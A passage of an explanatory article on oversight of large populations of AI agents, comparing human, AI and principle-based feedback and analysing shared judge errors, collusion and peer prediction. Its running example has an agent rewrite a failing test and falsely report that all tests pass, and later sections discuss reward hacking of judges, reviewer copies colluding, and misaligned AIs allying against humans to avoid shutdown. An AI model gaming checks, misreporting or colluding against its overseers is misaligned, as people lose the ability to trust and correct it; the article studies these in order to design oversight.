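# Human, AI and principle-based feedback as oversight signals for large populations of AI agents

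## The three kinds of feedback and what they are used for

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to write and run code or open web pages, and choosing each step based on earlier results. A judgement of an agent's work is an oversight signal if someone uses it to train an agent or to allow, stop or report what the agent does. People or other AI models can supply the signal, and either can follow a written set of principles. Chatbot developers have faced this choice for years, but it gets harder when they have to supervise an agent population, meaning many agents working at the same time, often copies of one model.

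In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic described a job on that scale. One of its engineers gave the model Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. The news site Mediasat reported that the model then coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (agents that take their tasks from a lead agent), which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The resulting system starts up on an ordinary laptop, where it can store files, use a network and show programs in windows. It has its own installer and a login screen. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* gives much the same account. On its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic puts the number of subagents that the model can coordinate at "hundreds or even more than a thousand".

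The engineer could have checked that work, but hardly by following it as it happened. If all thousand agents ran day and night for eight days, they put in 192,000 agent-hours, and someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need 96 years to watch it all. He could switch on the laptop to see whether the system boots, but that wouldn't tell him whether the login screen also lets in people with the wrong password.

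Some work needs no judge. An earlier version of the same model led 1,000 agents through a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and a result counted only once Lean's checker had accepted it. Software development can come fairly close to this. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel for three families of processor, a demanding test that a program either passes or fails. But no checker exists for whether code is safe and is what the engineer wanted. Somebody has to judge that, and in the operating-system run subagents did the reviewing.

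### Who judges, and by what standard

A developer must choose whether a person or a model judges, and whether the judge follows its own preference or a written text. The usual names for the methods each reflect only one of these choices. "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) and "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF) are named for the judge, which is a person in the first and a model in the second. "Constitutional AI", Anthropic's term for a method of its own, refers to the written list of principles by which the judge decides.

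| | Standard: the judge's own preference | Standard: a written text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: a person | RLHF where labellers simply pick the answer they like better | RLHF with labelling instructions |
| Judge: a model | RLAIF with a bare request for the better answer | Constitutional AI; RLAIF with detailed rating instructions |

Human feedback covers the upper row and AI feedback the lower one. Principle-based feedback covers the right-hand column, where the judge applies a written standard such as a constitution, a specification or a scoring rubric. That judge is usually a model, so people tend to picture only the bottom right cell when they think of it.

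Real systems mix these kinds of feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for its InstructGPT model. The team chose them by a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. With this much guidance, the labellers were hardly consulting their raw preferences. The team wrote that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers.

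Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make explicit whose standard human labellers apply, and that there are three possibilities. Labellers may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them at will. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as a representative sample of the public, whose decision counts because of who they are. Disagreement among labellers is noise to average away if they stand in for the designers, but it is the finding if they are there to report what a divided public thinks. InstructGPT's labellers were screened and given instructions, so they seem mostly to have extended the designers' views. That seems to be common. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for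 Human-Centered Large Language Models* that annotators do the labelling while a project manager or client often selects the values.

Written principles still need a judge to interpret them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 played the controller of a lift, bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. After a passenger mentioned a strict lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in for their own safety, then later released them on the reasoning that further confinement risked doing more harm than good. Both decisions fit the same law. A rule as short as "minimise harm" also leaves open whether harm to someone's feelings or reputation counts, and He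 and colleagues point out that a model may switch between readings from one case to the next. The standard Constitutional AI procedure lacks the appeals and precedents that courts use to limit such inconsistency.

### RLHF, step by step

RLHF began with agents. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compared two short stretches of an agent's behaviour, each a sequence of observations and actions, and picked the better one. The agents were simple simulated robots and Atari players. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a series of commands and their output.

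Suppose an agent on the operating-system project has to fix the login program because a test was able to log in with a wrong password. The developers sample two attempts from the same model. In attempt A, the agent corrects the password check and reports that another test, for very long passwords, still fails. In attempt B, the agent rewrites the failing test so that it passes, leaves the login program unchanged, and reports that all tests pass.

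A human labeller now compares the two. A labeller who reads the code changes will pick A, but one in a hurry may see "all tests pass" and pick B. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating such labels as ground truth, because people make them under instructions and time pressure and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To collect more comparisons in each sitting, they had labellers rank four to nine answers at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Suppose our labeller picks A.

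No developer can put a person in front of every answer that a model produces in training, so the next step is a substitute. A reward model is a model that learns from such comparisons to give any answer a score. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same result as 1 and 0.

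Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the labellers' choices. The penalty for each comparison is −log P(the answer the labeller chose). Suppose the reward model initially scores attempt B at 0.8 and attempt A at 0.2, which gives A a 35% chance of winning. If the labeller chose A, the penalty is 1.04. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, and once A leads by a full point, the penalty is down to 0.31. The same weights score all other answers, so the scores of attempts that resemble A tend to rise too, including those of attempts no person has seen. The whole method depends on this generalisation. Ouyang and colleagues had about 33,000 prompts in their comparison data, and the reward model had to generalise from these to everything else.

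Reinforcement learning comes last. The model under training produces fresh attempts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Left alone, this process finds answers that merely fool the reward model, so Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability that the model being trained gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability that it gave that answer before reinforcement learning. The number β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. An answer that was very unlikely at the start needs a much higher score for training to favor it.

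No human looks at the answers during this last step. Even in RLHF, a reward model scores the agent's answers during training, and human opinion affects the agent only through that model's predictions of it.

### RLAIF: a model does the labelling

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the Bradley–Terry formula as the probability that "a judge" prefers one item to another. The formula has no term for who the judge is, so a model can replace the human labeller without changing any later step.

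Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model, as the labeller. Their prompt describes the task, sometimes gives a few worked examples, then presents the two answers and ends with a cue such as "Preferred Response=". They recorded the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text, which show which answer it prefers and how strongly.

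Models, especially small ones, also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. So the team asked twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. If the labelling model gives attempt A 70% when A comes first and 50% when A comes second, the label is 60% for A and 40% for B. This soft label carries the labeller's uncertainty into the reward model. Training on it pushes the two scores apart only until the gap reaches log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whereas training on a person's plain choice of A keeps widening the gap until other comparisons stop it.

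One can also ask the labelling model to explain its thinking, then feed the explanation back in before it chooses. This might help with the login program if the model noticed, while explaining, that attempt B had altered the test.

Lee and colleagues also tried a version without any reward model, direct RLAIF. Reward models go stale: they learn from answers that the model gave before reinforcement learning, and as training goes on the answers look less and less like those. In the direct version the labelling model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The team took the probability of each rating and computed the average. If the labeller puts 20% on a 6, 50% on a 7 and 30% on an 8, the score is 7.1, which comes to about 0.36 after rescaling to the range from −1 to 1. (People rated the products of RLAIF about level with those of RLHF for summaries and helpful dialogue.)

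The labeller's criteria depended on the introduction to the prompt. The "base" version was essentially a question about which response was better, while the "detailed" one resembled the rating instructions that human annotators get. Adding a few paragraphs to this introduction is enough to move RLAIF from the left-hand column of the table to the right.

### Constitutional AI: critique, revision, and a principle out of the hat

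Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) coined the name RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Their method has two stages, and only the second resembles the pipelines above.

The first stage used critiques and revisions rather than comparisons between replies. The team took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. When asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The team then told it to identify anything harmful or illegal in that reply, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. When told to rewrite the reply, it advised against the hacking. The team ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round. It then trained a fresh model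 on the revised replies, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made no noticeable difference. The team kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. This is a concern for anyone who hopes to audit a population of agents by reading their explanations, which may be inaccurate even when the agents' outputs improve.

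In the login program example, this stage would use attempt B alone. Under a principle against concealing failures, the model might point out that it had changed the test without fixing the fault, then write a revision that repairs the password check. The revision becomes training material.

The later stage does use comparisons. A separate feedback model receives a conversation, two responses and one principle, again drawn at random from 16, and answers a multiple-choice question about which response fits the principle better. A typical principle is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. As in RLAIF, the probabilities of the two options become the label.

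The label for A and B now depends on which principle is drawn. If the principle is about honesty, the feedback model may give A 90%, which trains the reward model to score A 2.2 points above B. If it is about giving the user a satisfying result, B might win with 55% because of its clean report. (The numbers are invented, and the 16 principles of 2022 dealt with harm, not with code.) Bai and colleagues drew one principle per comparison and relied on the mix of principles across many comparisons to even out these differences. They found that the resulting reward model was more robust than one trained under a single principle. They also tried having the feedback model write out its reasoning before answering. Its probabilities were then close to 0% or 100%, and the trained assistants learned to give more extreme responses, so the team limited these labels to between 40% and 60%. Under that rule,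 the 90% for A would become 60%.

The remaining steps, training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning, are the same as in RLHF. The reward model learned from 182,831 comparisons that the AI had labelled for harmlessness and 135,296 that people had labelled for helpfulness, so the best-known example of principle-based feedback combined human and AI feedback. People also wrote the principles, in what the team called a fairly ad hoc way, and the examples that showed the feedback model how to apply them.

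### Feedback in training and feedback at run time

All three pipelines end by changing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The feedback affects behaviour only through this change, which makes some kinds of behaviour more likely and others less likely in every copy of the model. It does not approve or forbid any particular action.

Feedback at run time leaves the model's weights unchanged and decides whether a single action can go ahead, should be blocked, or needs human review. A monitor is an AI judge that watches agents while they work and can raise an alarm or block an action. A simpler, related system already runs alongside chat products. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse in requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If one of them triggers, an older model answers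 and the user gets a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of caution and accepts that they sometimes catch harmless requests.

Training and run-time checks can each draw on any of the three signals. A person can label attempt B as the worse one for next month's training run, or refuse to merge it this afternoon. A model with a rubric can do either. Errors spread differently in the two uses. In training, one bad label among a hundred thousand does little damage, but a consistent bias in the labels affects every copy of the model. Bai and colleagues saw a harmless case of this when they trained a model too long and it began telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. At run time, one missed error lets through one action, which is tolerable if the action adds a clumsy function name but much less so if it deletes a customer's database.

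Training and run-time oversight also differ in how much judging they need. A training run uses a fixed set of comparisons, whether the model is later run as ten copies or ten thousand. At run time, the number of judgements grows with every action each agent takes, and so does the cost. This largely explains the division of labour that Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes for the company's own codebases, where agents write code and review changes while people set the goals and review the output.

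Some researchers would rely mainly on oversight at run time. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that a capable model may pick up a goal in training that its developers never intended, and still behave well while it is being graded. Because RLHF and RLAIF cannot rule this out, the researchers propose governing agents from outside, with monitoring, explicit norms and sanctions. The worry is reasonable, but in a large population the monitors will mostly be models too, and their judgement will come from the same kinds of training that the researchers distrust.

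### Why a population is not just one agent many times over

The most obvious difference between the three kinds of feedback is the volume of work each can cover. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a set of experiments in which 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game. The agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests (proposed changes that someone must accept), or more than one a minute. A thousand agents at the same rate would open 17 a minute. A person could accept changes that quickly only without reading them.

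Agents running on the same model also share weights, so they tend to make similar choices. When 30 agents on one model came online together in an early version of the game experiment, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Thirty people starting a project would hardly ever pick the same name. In another group, where each agent was told to build something impressive, more than half chose one of the same two projects, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other. Matching names do no harm, but bad decisions repeat in the same way. A correlated failure occurs when several agents or judges go wrong on the same case, and it takes no coordination between them. If training has taught the model that rewriting a test is a fine way to make it pass, the developers may have a thousand agents with that habit. Anthropic expects agents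 in the world to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and presumably won't all be the same company's models, but still much less than people would.

Agents also interact, sometimes without communicating. Anthropic gave a group of agents job queues to manage on a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs accepted, the agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the programs made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. A monitor that judged each agent separately might have found little wrong, because requesting slots was part of the agents' task. Pierucci and colleagues expect worse problems of this kind, in which agents that pass every individual audit gradually begin scheming together as they interact repeatedly. A human labeller who compares two attempts by one agent cannot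 see these group effects, and neither can a model with a constitution in its prompt, unless someone shows it what the whole group is doing.

Finally, the agents judge each other. Anthropic set 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects for security holes, had them review one another's findings, and had another agent decide which findings were both new and valid. With Anthropic's stronger model, the group found 266. This is AI feedback at run time, and it may be the only kind of review that can keep up with such volumes. It also puts the overseers inside the population, where they can collude, which here means jointly defeating a check they were supposed to carry out, whether or not they agreed to. If the reviewer of attempt B is a copy of the agent that wrote it, and training made both favor reports that all tests pass, the reviewer may well approve the change for the same reason the author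 made it.

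## What theory says about shared errors, votes and collusion

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance per day of rewriting a failing test and reporting that everything passes. The developer should expect 100 failures a day. If the agents fail independently, the count will stay close to that, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. A day with more than 150 failures would come less than once in a thousand years, so a team that can clean up 150 bad changes a day would almost never fall behind.

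Now suppose all 10,000 agents share the same weights and fail only when one trigger occurs, such as a new version of the testing software whose error messages the model misreads. On 99 days out of 100 the trigger is absent and no agent fails. On the remaining day all of them fail, and the clean-up team faces 10,000 bad changes at once. The mean is still 100 failures a day, but the standard deviation is now about 995.

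Most real populations will fall somewhere between these extremes. If r is the error correlation between any two agents (a number from −1 to 1 for how far their errors move together, with 0 for no linear relation), then for n agents with failure probability p:

variance of the number of failures = n · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1) · r)

With 10,000 agents, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 10 to about 100. Anyone comparing just two agents would hardly notice a correlation that small.

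An average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to the worst day. A developer who tests the agents on 1,000 old tasks will see no failures if none of those tasks contains the trigger. Shared weights do make the fault easier to reproduce and repair, because developers need only one copy to reproduce it and can fix every copy with one round of retraining. But someone has to notice the fault first, which depends on the judges.

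### What a panel of judges is worth

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several and take a majority vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about when this works. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them right, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether a code change is safe. If every voter is right with the same probability p, p is above one half, and the voters err independently, then the majority vote of a group of three or more is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

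If judges err independently and each is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 89.6% of the time, among five 94.2%, and among eleven 98.8%. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. With five judges who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

Judges are independent here if, once you know whether the change is safe, knowing one judge's verdict doesn't help you predict another's. Judges who all read the same misleading report are unlikely to meet that condition. Suppose three quarters of the changes are easy, and each judge gets 95% of those right. The other quarter are deceptive, like attempt B on the login program with its altered test and clean report, and each judge gets only 35% right. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall. But a majority of three is now right 81.5%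 of the time, a majority of five 80.8%, and a majority of eleven 78.7%, which is worse than a single judge. As the panel grows further, its accuracy falls towards 75%, because a very large panel gets almost every easy case right and almost every deceptive case wrong.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's two premises are in tension, and that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible results from premises nobody can justify. They keep the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable, which holds for many mixtures of easy and hard cases, though not for the one above.

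For scores, as opposed to votes, a short derivation shows how much a panel loses when its members share errors. Let n judges score a piece of work. Each score is the true quality plus an error, the errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation r. The variance of the average score adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and divides by n²:

variance of the average = (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = (σ² / n) · (1 + (n − 1)r)

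The average of m independent judges would have variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Judges on the panel | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

If judges' errors have a positive correlation r, any number of judges counts as at most 1/r independent ones. Correlations among AI judges are large enough that ten count as 3.51 independent judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), and nine count as 2.18 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

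The formula also shows that money for a larger panel is better spent on a judge whose errors are unrelated to the others' than on another judge of the same kind. Five judges with r = 0.5 are worth 1.67 independent ones. A sixth of the same kind raises that to 1.71, while a sixth with unrelated errors raises it to 2.67, provided the developer gives that judge three eighths of the total weight. That judge could be a person or a model from another provider, as long as the errors really are unrelated.

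The derivation assumes that errors average to zero, so it leaves out any bias that all the judges share. If every judge scores confident reports half a point too high, the average of a thousand judges will also be half a point too high.

The other caution is that the effective number can at best serve as a warning about majority votes. A majority vote depends only on whether more than half the judges are right, so it matters how their errors cluster, and a single correlation can't capture that. In the panel with the easy and deceptive cases, the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.42. By the formula, eleven such judges count as 2.1 independent judges, yet their majority is right less often than one judge alone. Suppose instead that on 42% of cases all the judges repeat one shared verdict, which is right 80% of the time, and on the other cases they judge independently. Each judge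 is still right 80% of the time and the correlation is still 0.42, but a very large panel would be right almost 92% of the time, compared with 75% for an equally large panel in the first example.

### Why hard training finds the judge's mistakes

So far this section has covered accidental errors by the judges. Training makes the errors worse than accidental, because it searches for high scores, which can come from good work or from a judge's mistake.

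Suppose a model fixes the login program honestly in 999 attempts out of 1,000, and the judge gives each of these fixes a score of 3. In the remaining attempt, the model finds by chance a trick that achieves nothing but that the judge scores at 10. A developer who samples 10 attempts and keeps the one with the highest score gets the trick 1% of the time. With 1,000 attempts this rises to 63%, and with 10,000 it happens almost every time. A judge that is 99.9% reliable on a random attempt can therefore be wrong almost every time about the attempt the developer keeps.

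Reinforcement learning carries out a similar search. The penalty in the RLHF formula, with its strength β, slows this down without preventing it. Once training has fully maximised the penalised reward, the probability of an answer is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where r(x, y) is the answer's score and π₀ its probability before training. The trick leads the honest fix by 7 points, so training multiplies its odds by e^(7/β). With β = 2 the model ends up using the trick in about 3% of attempts. With β = 1 it does so in 52%, and with β = 0.5 in 99.9%. A developer can keep β high, but then the model also learns less from the scores that were right.

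This arithmetic applies whoever supplies the score, but different tricks work on different judges. Human labellers can fall for a confident report, and Pierucci and colleagues cite earlier research in which RLHF made wrong answers more persuasive, so that people became worse overseers exactly where they were needed. An AI judge may respond to phrasing that no person would care about. The obvious way to game a written rubric is to exploit whatever it omits.

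A panel of judges helps if its members have different weak spots. Suppose one judge of five falls for the trick and gives it 10, while the other four give it 0. The average is 2, lower than the 3 for the honest fix, so training makes the trick rarer. If all five share the weak spot, the average is 10, and the four extra judges add cost but no protection. Training then puts the trick into the weights of every agent in the population, so one judge's rare mistake can become the common trigger in the 10,000-agent example.

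### The inspector and the bribe

Everything above can happen with judges who are doing their honest best. Economists have spent more time on the ones who aren't. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper whose published version appeared in 1986, modelled a hierarchy of three: a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. (To keep this agent apart from the AI kind, call him the worker, and call the supervisor the inspector.)

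In Tirole's example, the worker makes pieces, some of which are faulty. The principal sees only that the pieces arrive. The inspector examines a sample and reports how many were faulty, but she can always report fewer than she found. If the principal can see every payment between the parties, he can easily solve the problem by paying the inspector a flat wage, so that lying gains her nothing, and docking the worker's pay according to her report.

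Then Tirole allows hidden side payments. The worker now gains if the inspector reports no faults, and the two can share the gain. Her report, which would otherwise give the principal all her information for an ordinary wage, becomes worthless whatever he pays her, and he would do better not to hire her. Tirole calls this example extreme. If the principal can observe anything else correlated with true quality, such as later customer complaints, he can tie the inspector's pay to that and give her a reason to be strict.

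A scheme is collusion-proof if no side deal can leave the inspector and the worker both better off than honest reporting would. The 1986 version makes room for such schemes by letting the inspector hide evidence but not fabricate it. Suppose the worker loses 50 whenever she hands over a faulty piece. He would pay up to 50 for her silence, so the principal has to offer her at least 50 for handing it over. If the worker can only bribe her with clumsy favours, and a favour that costs him 50 is worth 30 to her, then 30 is enough. In general:

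bonus for evidence ≥ k × the worker's loss from that evidence

where k is what one unit of bribe is worth to the inspector. The principal can also cut the worker's penalty, which makes the inspector's silence cheaper to outbid but gives the worker less reason to be careful. And the evidence has to be hard. If the inspector could invent faults, the bonus would only encourage her to do so. *PROVE* (2026) carries a similar idea over to AI reviewers, rewarding them for evidence that the environment itself can check.

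The worker can get around the bonus by paying the inspector beforehand not to inspect, so that the inspector never has any evidence to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended the model to this case in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* and found that the principal can ignore it if inspection takes little effort and is likely to turn something up. The equivalent for an AI reviewer would be approving a change without opening the files, and long, tedious changes meet neither condition.

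AI agents have no wages to share, but they can trade approvals, and Tirole expected most hidden transfers to be non-monetary. He also argued that long relationships help people enforce such deals, which in his view explains why firms hire outside consultants and governments move civil servants between posts. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends that AI developers rotate agents' partners and model versions, and deny the team that tunes the agents access to the monitors' settings. Rotation breaks up relationships but doesn't remove the incentive to collude. In the experiments in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), collusion formed again around a replacement agent as long as that incentive remained.

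Tirole's model fits copies of a single AI model less well. His worker and inspector have separate interests, so the worker has to bribe the inspector to stay silent, and the principal can offer the inspector more to report. A reviewer with the same weights as the author may approve the work without a bribe. In that case the developer has no bribe to outbid and again faces the problem of shared errors.

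### Drexler's case for many untrusted systems

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that some AI safety researchers were too quick to dismiss using AI systems to check each other's work. These researchers assumed that systems capable enough to do this would also be capable enough to collude against the people overseeing them. Drexler argues that collusion needs favourable conditions, and that designers control most of them.

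| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| A plan that survives some defectors | A plan that one defector can ruin |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Free communication | A few restricted channels |
| Repeated decisions that all can observe | One-off decisions, little visibility |
| Common knowledge of all this | Ignorance of the wider situation |

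Drexler argues that the right-hand column also describes sensible engineering. A developer who wants good answers would anyway have several different systems propose solutions and several others criticise them, and would show each system only what its task requires. Each of these systems could be individually untrustworthy. In 2025 Drexler restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* and described an organisation in which AI systems compete to draft and criticise plans, people choose among the plans, specialised agents carry them out in small steps, and further systems monitor the work and report to people.

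A group of reviewers can be much more likely to expose deception if its members notice different things. Suppose 20 reviewers look at a deceptive piece of work and each has a 10% chance of exposing it. If their chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will expose it. If all 20 are copies that notice the same things, the chance is still 10%.

The main reply is that agents can cooperate without sharing goals. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AI systems at odds with humanity may still ally with each other, so people cannot count on playing them off against one another. Two systems with unrelated aims can both prefer a deal that gives each an even chance of getting its way to the certainty of being switched off. If they can predict each other well enough, they may reach that deal without exchanging a message.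 Only directly opposed aims would rule it out, and nobody knows how to train those in reliably. Other critics doubt that the conditions in the table will hold, because language models learn from much the same text and developers will want to connect them to the internet, where restricting communication is hard.

Drexler answers that he set out to refute the claim that capable AI systems will always collude. One arrangement in which they don't is enough to refute it, so an example of another arrangement in which they do doesn't count against him. He also accepts that for some purposes a designer has to treat several copies of a model as one source of information.

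His logic seems right, but the result is weaker than a developer needs. His argument concerns systems that answer questions, preferably once and with no memory of earlier rounds, while coding agents work side by side for days, read each other's messages and can see who approved what. A thousand subagents on one model meet the first condition in the right-hand column and few of the others. A developer could change that, with some loss of convenience. Even a perfect defence against collusion would not remove the agents' shared blind spots.

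### Paying judges when nobody knows the answer

Tirole's principal can reward evidence, but often there is none because nobody can say for certain whether a reviewer was right. Peer prediction can still reward honest reports by scoring each judge against another. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed it for things like product reviews, but their worked example also applies to code.

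Suppose half of all changes are sound and half are flawed. A reviewer forms a good impression of a sound change 85% of the time and of a flawed change 45% of the time, so 65% of all impressions are good. Given a change's true quality, the reviewers' impressions are independent.

Paying two reviewers simply for agreeing doesn't work here. A reviewer with a bad impression can work out that the other still has a 54% chance of a good one, so she would do better to report "good". Miller and colleagues instead turn her report into a forecast. If she reports "bad", the system puts the chance that the other reviewer will report "good" at 54%. If she reports "good", it puts that chance at 71%. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever the other reviewer then reports. With a bad impression, she can expect:

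honest report: 0.54 · ln 0.54 + 0.46 · ln 0.46 = −0.69

false report: 0.54 · ln 0.71 + 0.46 · ln 0.29 = −0.75

She does better by being honest, and the same holds when her impression is good. The organiser can add a constant to the scores so that nobody owes anything, and can scale them all up enough to make careful reading worth the effort.

But this calculation assumes that the other reviewer is honest. Suppose both reviewers always report "good" without opening the file. Each then scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, every time, while two honest reviewers average −0.63. If only one of them switches to "bad", that reviewer scores −0.62, so neither has a reason to stop. Miller and colleagues knew that raters might collude and suggested picking the comparison reviewer at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and funding each reviewer's payment from the others' payments so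 that the whole group can't gain at once. The last measure removes the profit from always reporting "good", but a reviewer who does so still has no reason to switch.

Later designs use many tasks at once. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) describes one by Dasgupta and Ghosh, which rewards reviewers for agreeing on the same task and subtracts a penalty for how often their reports match across different tasks. In the code example, honest reviewers agree on the same change 62.5% of the time and match on unrelated changes 54.5% of the time, so they earn the difference, 0.08 per task. Reviewers who always report "good" match 100% in both cases and earn nothing.

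That fixes the simplest failure, but reviewers can also coordinate on something visible and irrelevant. Suppose half of all changes include the sentence "all tests pass", and every reviewer approves exactly those. Reviewers then agree 100% of the time on the same change and 50% of the time on unrelated changes, so their reward is the difference, 0.5, which is about six times the reward for honest reading. Human reviewers would have to arrange this, but copies of one model might do it without any arrangement if training made them all more likely to approve changes that include the sentence.

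Researchers have begun to apply peer prediction to language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model by how much its answer helps a second model predict what a third will report, and presents the method as resistant to deception even when the supervisor is weaker than the models under test. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) makes the questionable assumption that models run separately give independent reports once the truth is fixed. Separate runs make the random part of each answer independent, but the models can still err together because of shared training or a shared misleading input, such as the sentence "all tests pass", which will sway every copy that reads it.

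The method is also easy to get wrong. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which tests AI-assisted ways of doing economic theory, one system tried to use peer prediction to elicit honest grades. Its internal reviewer rejected the scheme because the scoring statistic was unrelated to what the grader had seen and so couldn't reward honesty.

Miller and colleagues mention that the problem is simpler if the organiser has an independent way to check, since he can then score judges on how well they predict what he finds. For code, that could be a hidden test, or an engineer who closely reads a random sample of changes. The judges must not know beforehand which changes the engineer will read.

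## Training experiments that compare the three signals

Theory can show what happens when judges share errors, but not how often real judges err or how much their errors harm a model trained on their verdicts. Researchers can measure this directly by training copies of one model on different signals and comparing the results. Four experiments from 2022 to 2024 established this approach. Their models are now several generations old and answered questions instead of working as agents, but the case for replacing human labellers with models still relies on these experiments. A 2026 statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites the experiment by Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback.

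### Human feedback against none

Ouyang and colleagues compared a model trained with human feedback to one trained without it. They took GPT-3, which had been trained only to continue text, fine-tuned it on example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and then applied RLHF. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), OpenAI's labellers preferred the resulting InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3.

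Those figures combine the effects of the example answers and the comparisons. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against a model trained on the examples alone, which is a better estimate of what the comparisons added.

InstructGPT also improved on some measures other than graders' preferences. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only information from the source, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave fewer toxic answers when prompted to be respectful, though it did no better on two tests of social bias. RLHF made the model worse at some standard language tests, including translation from French, until the team mixed some of the original text-prediction training back in.

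The labellers who graded InstructGPT came from the group whose comparisons had trained it. In a preliminary check, labellers who had supplied no training data preferred its outputs at about the same rate, so the model had probably learnt more than just the first group's quirks. It remained unclear how wider groups of users would judge it.

### Constitutional AI and the evasive assistant

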